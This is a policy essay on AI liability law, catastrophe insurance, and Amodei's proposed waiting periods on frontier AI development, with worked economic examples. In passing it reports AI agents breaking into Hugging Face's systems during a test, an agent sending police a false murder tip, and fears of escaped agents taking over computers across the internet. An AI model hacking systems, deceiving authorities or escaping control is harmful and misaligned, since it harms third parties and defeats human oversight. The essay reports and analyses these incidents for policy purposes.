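Most of the federal proposals rely at least partly on reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act treats AI as a product but holds developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Hawley and Murphy's bill applies a similar standard to hacking and adds criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A careful developer would usually owe no damages under these bills, so the bills wouldn't correct the case in the example, where a carefully tested model's harms still exceed its benefits.

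The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the AI LEAD Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The association's members would earn fees from lawsuits under the act. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, says the act would set back American AI and the economy.

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Sacks and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, think existing liability would work better. Sacks has also told AI companies to stop pretending they need an approval process "that supersedes product liability" (Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, because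 courts have hardly begun to decide whether the developer or the user is responsible. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing bills on liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Lawsuits could also bring back an approval requirement. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that an outside group has approved. If the judge agreed, OpenAI would need permission at an earlier stage than Anthropic did in June, under criteria that no legislature had written.

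### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected cost to society is $1 billion. If the developer has $10 billion in assets, it expects to pay 1% of that, or $100 million. A $400 million safeguard that removes the danger costs less than the harm society expects, but the developer loses money by installing it.

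Bankruptcy is a real possibility in this industry. Parents have sued the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers' suicides, and Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that the company has filed for bankruptcy. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

Weil suggests that courts could make up the difference by awarding punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a dangerous act happens to do little harm. In the example, the developer's expected payment for the catastrophe is $900 million too low. Suppose the model also has a 20% chance of causing a minor breach. Punitive damages of $4.5 billion after each minor breach would add $900 million to the developer's expected payment and correct its incentive.

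A judge would have difficulty estimating how likely the catastrophe was. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. If a breach cost $5 million to clean up, nine times that would be $45 million, or 1% of what the example requires.

Under strict liability, developers also pay late, often years after a release, and the reward for being first remains. Strict liability works much like a tax equal to the harm, and in Qi's model of rival firms, such a tax recovered only about half of the lost welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a developer that is too optimistic expects to owe little under charges for actual harm, and strict liability has the same weakness.

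### Which harms a court could price

A court needs a victim, a defendant and a figure for the loss. The harms from AI releases differ widely on all three.

| Harm | Could a court price it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Yes, from the cost of the clean-up | Proving carelessness, unless liability is strict |
| Grok's sexual images | Yes, as courts do for other distress | Few victims sue |
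| A break-in by a criminal using a model | Yes, but not the model's share of the blame | The criminal might have managed without it |
| Sora's fake news clips | Only for people or firms shown in them | Nobody can sue for the public's loss of trust |
| Higher electricity bills | Yes, roughly | The data centre bought power lawfully at the market price |
| Exhaust from on-site generators | Partly | Showing which illnesses it caused |
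| Carbon dioxide | No | Millions of sources and victims worldwide |

The Hugging Face breach is close to an ideal case for liability, but only because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events in the attack without finding out whose model was behind it. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Kahn describes a longer delay, in which Anthropic took months to disclose that its agent had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 9 October a White House task force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Prompt disclosure makes liability much more effective, because a victim can't sue an unknown developer.

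Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes St. Clair v. X.AI, in which a woman claims that Grok altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She sued only the developer, not the users who asked for the pictures, and her claims include strict liability for a defective design. If a tenth of the 1.8 million sexualised images that The New York Times counted showed women who objected, and those women all sued and won $5,000 per image, xAI would owe $900 million, far more than a filter costs. If only one in a hundred of them sued, it would owe about $9 million.

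Courts haven't settled whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, also protects AI companies. AI companies may be less able to rely on it than websites are because their models help create the content.

Harm to a named business is also fairly easy to price. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over AI search summaries that falsely described a state lawsuit against the company. Customers cancelled their contracts after seeing the claim, and the company says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

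Many losses are too small to take to court. If a fraud enabled by AI costs five million people $20 each, the total is $100 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $20. A group lawsuit can solve this if the victims lost money in the same way to the same company, but not if thousands of criminals used a dozen different models.

When a customer's use of an AI harms someone else, the developer may try to make the customer pay. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A third party who never agreed to those terms can still sue the developer, but the terms may help the developer recover the money from its customer. The loss could then fall on a small firm that can neither inspect the model nor pay. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), Blackburn's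 draft would bar enforcement of terms that unreasonably limit liability.

When a criminal uses an AI model to cause harm, strict liability may also hold the wrong party responsible. If a clinic can ignore a free software update for a year and still recover its whole loss from the model's developer, it has less reason to install the next one. Courts can deal with this by reducing compensation for careless victims.

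### What insurance can add

Liability insurance can make a company pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. The insurer charges a premium based on the expected loss and can lower the premium for a company that takes precautions.

Suppose the law required the developer with $10 billion in assets to buy $20 billion of cover. In a catastrophe, victims would receive $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $200 million, and the developer's total expected cost would rise from $100 million to $300 million. Suppose also that a $120 million safety programme would halve the risk. Without insurance, the programme would save the developer $50 million, so the developer wouldn't run it. With insurance, it would save the developer $150 million if the insurer could see that it worked and cut the premium, but only $50 million if the insurer couldn't.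 In that case, the developer would also have less reason than before to prevent smaller accidents that the insurance covered in full.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) finds more scope for insurance to make companies more careful, on balance, about rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders than about everyday accidents. It estimates that no company has ever assembled more than about $20 billion of such cover. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, could each pay that much themselves, so insurance does little to address the risk that damages would exceed their assets. It could make much more difference for smaller developers.

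A firm's size classification can change quickly. The paper counts Anthropic among the smaller firms, with annual revenue of about $2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic took in more than eight times that amount.

The paper still recommends that the largest developers insure against catastrophes, for reasons other than limited assets. Their founders tend to be overconfident, and each developer spends too little on safety research that its rivals can copy. The paper proposes a law that would require a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, and bar each from using an insurer of its own. A shared insurer could pay for common research, as American car insurers do through an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though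 the company did not fund the paper.

Insurers are far from offering this. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a four-hundredth of $20 billion. The largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, said such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

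Many ordinary insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI claims. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to policies covering directors and professional mistakes. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for other insurers.

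Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer pays about $50 million a year and rarely much more than twice that. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and its failure triggers every claim, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $5 billion. The average payout is still $50 million a year, but the insurer needs access to 100 times that amount.

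Some in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. Taxpayers would then pay for harm that the price of the model left out, which would bring back the original problem. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for this cover. The premiums would amount to a corrective tax, and officials would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Panellists at a Washington discussion considered a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with special liability rules for nuclear power. They thought that AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes so fast and different companies' systems may share weaknesses (Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*).

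Insurance can also discourage companies from recording problems. Sacks suggested that if a developer's staff reported a safety issue under the White House accord, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny coverage to the company's directors. He saw this as a way to give the accord force, but it also gives executives a reason to want fewer reports.

### Small firms, large firms and open models

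Strict liability without compulsory insurance favours small developers at the public's expense, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose three developers each run the same 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. A company with $300 billion in assets expects to pay $1 billion, one with $10 billion expects to pay $100 million, and a start-up with $50 million expects to pay $500,000. A large company might move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary to limit its liability.

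Requiring $20 billion of cover would reverse this advantage. At a 1% risk, the start-up's premium would be $200 million, four times its assets, while the largest company might persuade the government to let it carry the risk itself. A start-up that adapted a fairly harmless model, with a risk of one in 100,000, would pay a premium of $200,000, plus whatever the insurer charged to test the model.

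Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of what happened when Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to carry insurance. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, and pollution then fell sharply. The producers that left were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. Making firms cover their own risks may therefore mean accepting some loss of competition.

Compulsory insurance would also give insurers some of the power that officials used in June. Armilla, an insurer that tests AI models before covering them, refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health (Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026)). If every insurer did the same, a start-up in those fields couldn't legally operate and would have no official to appeal to. Even without a legal requirement, large customers usually expect suppliers to have liability cover, so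 start-ups could lose sales because of the new exclusions.

Kahn warns that strict liability could push AI developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for harm its customers cause with its model may prefer to sell the finished product, such as legal software, and supervise it directly. Start-ups that build on the model would then compete with their own supplier.

Kahn also expects strict liability to discourage open models. Open-weight developers earn nothing from most of their users, so they have little revenue to pay for those users' accidents. The effect depends heavily on how the law treats misuse. Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, a developer would not be automatically liable if a user intended the harm or if a company that altered the model was careless, but it would still be liable for accidents that were nobody else's fault.

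Such a law would burden American developers most. A US court could collect from Amazon for harm done by Ergo, but would struggle to collect from Moonshot in China. Porcaro suggests making a model's host and its user jointly liable, which would cover an American firm that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro for paying customers. That firm would pass the cost on to the start-ups that rent the model from it, while a criminal who runs a private copy would pay nothing.

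## Mandatory waiting periods and joint slowdowns

Liability would make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but the developer would still be racing its rivals. In the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing that race by holding every leading developer to the same limits.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI made little sense when people first called for it in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its own successors, a process they call recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and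 do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### What Amodei proposed

The September essay proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Their governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Developers would keep training models but would spend more time making them safe.

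The second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November and outlines a US law. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to:

1. assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents;
2. let the government or licensed outsiders test their models;
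3. admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee;
4. wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones;
5. show that safety and security have kept up before a model passes certain levels of ability.

The government could block both a model's release and its training or use inside the company. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

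The government's restrictions in June kept new models from customers. Amodei's waiting period would instead stop a developer from using a new model in its own research, while still letting it sell the model on the first day. This would slow the growth in what an escaped agent could do, giving evaluators and software maintainers more time to prepare, but it wouldn't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

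Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research on making AI more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse.

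Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them without breaking a promise. Many people think it broke one in February. The 14-day rule also binds only Anthropic. If the company started selling a new model immediately, a rival's engineers could use it to write research code while Anthropic's own researchers were still waiting.

### How much time a wait buys

Research continues during a waiting period because the developer still has its previous model. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, so that building the next one takes 120 days with its help and 240 days without. If the developer has to wait 60 days to use the new model, it can do a quarter of the work in that time with the old one. The rest takes 90 days with the new model, so the next model arrives after 150 days instead of 120, a delay of 30 days.

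If the new model made research only 10% faster, the same wait would delay progress by about 5 days. The rule therefore slows progress most when AI is speeding up its own development the most, which is when Amodei wants it to. After four generations that each doubled the speed of research, the total delay would be 120 days.

More detailed models give similar figures. The last row covers Anthropic's postponement of a single training run.

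| Measure | Estimate by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
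| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous abilities |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's figures, so the two sets of estimates don't confirm each other. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock also assume, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

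In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of about a third of a year. At roughly two days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

Gan's model of three racing laboratories gives another reason why slowing down is hard. If the laboratories halved the share of their computing power used for research, the dangerous period would last 22 months instead of 18, because their total computing power doubles every six months. Even so, Gan finds that speed matters more than spending on safety. In the starting scenario, requiring each laboratory to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a slow pace shared by all three would cut it to 4%. Gan expects that the White House accord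 will not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up as it does now.

Many critics want a delay much longer than 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how short that is. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and he believes developers can build AI safely.

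### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Extra time helps only if people use it to learn something or to make the technology safer. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a risky technology's dangers as time passes, and some of the damage may be impossible to undo, so gradual adoption is best. In Gans's model, society learns from public use, and faster adoption is better as long as people can reverse the decision.

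This example shows how much depends on being able to reverse deployment. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. At full scale, it brings a gain of 10 a year if good and a loss of 14 a year if bad. Officials choose a scale for the first year, then choose one for the second based on what they have learned. They have a 20% chance of learning which kind it is in the first year if nobody uses it, a 60% chance if they start at a tenth of full scale, and a 100% chance if they start at full scale. The table shows the average total gain over two years.

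| Scale in the first year | If nobody can reduce the scale later | If officials can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One tenth | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Full | −4.0 | 3.0 |

When officials can switch the technology off, starting at full scale is slightly better than a small trial because they learn more. When they can't, starting at full scale is by far the worst choice. A hosted chatbot belongs mostly in the first case (the last column) and a model with published weights in the second (the middle column).

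In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in one model where nobody can reduce the scale of a technology after raising it. They conclude that officials should cap how far the technology can grow in each period and move the cap as evidence comes in. Officials would set the cap by working out the path they would follow if they controlled the technology themselves. In the example, they would allow a tenth of full scale in the first year, then lift the cap in the second if the technology proved good and leave it unchanged otherwise. Without a cap, a developer that counted only 2 of the 14 in losses would start at full scale, where it would expect to gain 4 a year.

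The developer may go more slowly than the cap allows, and officials don't need to know why. The developer knows at least as much as they do and is keener on the technology. If it still holds back, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something by waiting, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society doesn't lose by this. No other rule guarantees society a better result when officials can't tell what the developer knows or how far its interests differ from the public's. The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that officials would never later want to replace, at least when the technology can take only a limited number of scales. A developer that expects officials to change a rule may act to influence the change.

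The cap also works when time makes the technology safer as well as better understood, for example because safety research catches up or lawmakers have time to act. But officials have to calculate their own best path, and nobody has reliable figures for the danger of frontier AI or for how quickly people will learn about it. The model also has a single developer, so it leaves out the race between developers.

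Amodei's waiting period is cruder than this. It sets a length of time but doesn't limit how large each jump in ability can be, and his wording lets the agency lengthen the wait but doesn't mention shortening it. His fifth principle, which ties each level of ability to proof of safety, is closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap. Lifland would rather limit the computing power developers use for AI research, which a regulator could measure more easily than safety. Lifland thinks that, given the current science of risk assessment, officials can't avoid contested judgements about which models to block.

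### When a wait could make models worse

Qi warns that a mandatory waiting period could backfire. Qi considers a rule under which a firm announces that its model is finished, the regulator freezes the model, and the firm may release it only after a fixed period. Firms would still want to be first to market, so Qi argues that they would announce earlier and release a less finished model.

The earlier 60/40 example shows the size of the claimed effect. Without a wait, the first release comes at 0.72 with a quality of 0.51. With a wait of 0.5, under Qi's formula, firms would finish at 0.22 and still release at 0.72. Quality would fall to 0.20, and harm would rise from 0.24 to 0.64.

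But Qi's own equations don't support this. A frozen wait postpones income by the same amount for the firm that goes first and the firm that follows, so both lose about 5% and neither has a new reason to hurry. The best time to finish stays at 0.72 and the model comes out at 1.22, with its quality still a mediocre 0.51.

Qi's effect would appear if firms were racing to meet a date that the rule didn't move. Suppose a foreign rival, which the rule doesn't cover, is certain to launch at 1.5. Without the rule, a firm would release just before that, with a quality of 0.78. If it had to freeze its model for 0.5 first, it would finish by 1.0 with a quality of 0.63, and the harm would rise from 0.05 to about 0.14. It would still choose to go first, because that would earn it 0.33, compared with 0.27 for going second.

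Freezing a model has another drawback that doesn't depend on the race. If testers find a fault during the wait and the developer can't fix it, the public still gets the faulty model afterward. Qi points out that a minimum quality standard avoids this, because a firm can keep improving its model until it passes. Qi accepts that a waiting period with the model frozen may still be worthwhile if it lets officials reject bad models.

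Qi expects that letting the firm keep improving its model during the wait would raise quality, to about 0.70 in the example. But a firm could then announce a half-built model with a quality of 0.22, keep working on it and release it at 0.72, just as it would have without the rule. Such a wait needs a starting point that a firm can't easily fake, such as the day it gives testers a model that passes a basic standard.

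None of this applies directly to Amodei's wait, which starts when training ends and neither freezes the model nor delays its sale. It would apply to his proposal to let the government block releases, if officials insisted on approving one exact version. They could avoid most of the problem by letting developers repair the model and then testing only the changes.

China's rules come closest to the system Qi analyses. Since August 2023, companies there have had to file their generative AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Qi says research is needed to determine whether this lowers the quality of Chinese models.

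### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. As the worked example showed, an agreement that makes the public safer can also raise the companies' profits, so a court can't tell from those profits whether the companies meant to protect the public or themselves.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September essay soon after it appeared, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat this public support as an unlawful agreement among competitors.

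The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, since companies may lawfully express the same opinion in public. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports Amodei's view that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile "voluntarily work together to set standards". He admitted that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

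Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust (competition) law to cover talks about safety. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both could be right, because companies that agree on release dates limit what is sold, while those that share testing methods or warn each other about a break-in don't.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would be hard to keep narrow, since companies that meet to discuss how long to hold back a model also learn about each other's launch plans, and could easily go on to discuss prices. With guidance, companies would know beforehand which talks regulators accept, but they would have less protection than under an exemption because customers could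 still sue.

Competition law is an obstacle when companies want to slow down together before a law requires it. It doesn't prevent a company from waiting on its own, as Anthropic does for 14 days, or Congress from making every frontier developer wait.

Outside evaluators could help at that stage. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint depends on rivals quickly seeing each other slow down. Evaluators inside every company could publish whether each one is slowing down, without the companies talking to each other. But they would need enough access, and the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

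### Who gains from a slowdown

White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a related objection from a different political direction. Karpf agrees that the commercial race makes the worst outcomes likely and that regulation can change it, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote the first essay, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

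Scientific American reported similar suspicions in June, when Anthropic called for a pause days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares. When the second essay appeared, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The parts of the plan would affect competitors quite differently, and the wait would hurt the leading developer most. Suppose Anthropic is 120 days ahead of a rival and the wait sets it back 30 days with each new model. If the rival's models are too far behind the frontier for the rule to cover them, Anthropic's lead is gone after four models. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose this rule.

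Requirements for tests, risk reports and evaluators are more useful to a company that wants to keep others out, because their costs are largely fixed. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt small companies that are not at the frontier, and the November plan does so. But a newcomer would still face all the requirements at once when its models became good enough to take customers from Anthropic.

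Sacks's charge is strongest against Amodei's proposals on China. Amodei wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. Both measures would slow the developers whose cheap open-weight models compete directly with Anthropic's. National security is a serious reason for the chip controls, but Anthropic would profit from them whether or not they made anyone safer.

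Other parts of the November plan go against Anthropic's interests. Zvi quotes Amodei arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. OpenAI has asked Congress to override the states. Zvi supports Amodei on both points but doubts that compulsory audits and risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He writes that Anthropic produced one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

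Whatever Amodei's motives, lawmakers can limit the danger of capture by having a public agency, not the leading companies, decide what counts as a much more capable model. The agency could decide this after consulting smaller developers and the makers of open models. Karpf objects to companies setting the pace for themselves, and an agency with its own testers would largely answer that objection.

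### Developers outside the agreement

The American and Chinese governments both rejected the September plan. Alberto reports that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by 126 days and Chinese developers carried on as before, the delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei hopes that chip controls will keep China far enough behind to make such a delay acceptable. Lifland thinks that safety requires years of delay, that the lead is far too short to allow this, and that only an agreement with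 China could.

Chinese developers that distil American models might slow down too, but Amodei's wait doesn't delay sales. Unless the developer restricted access, a Chinese company could spend the 60 days training its own model on the new model's answers, while the new model's developer couldn't use it for research at all. Extending the wait to general sale would prevent this, but it would cost the developer revenue and keep the model from everyone else.

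An agreement would also need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Embedded evaluators might do this for American companies, but China is unlikely to let them into its laboratories, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either government could use it to warn the other that an agent has escaped, but not to check whether the other has slowed down.
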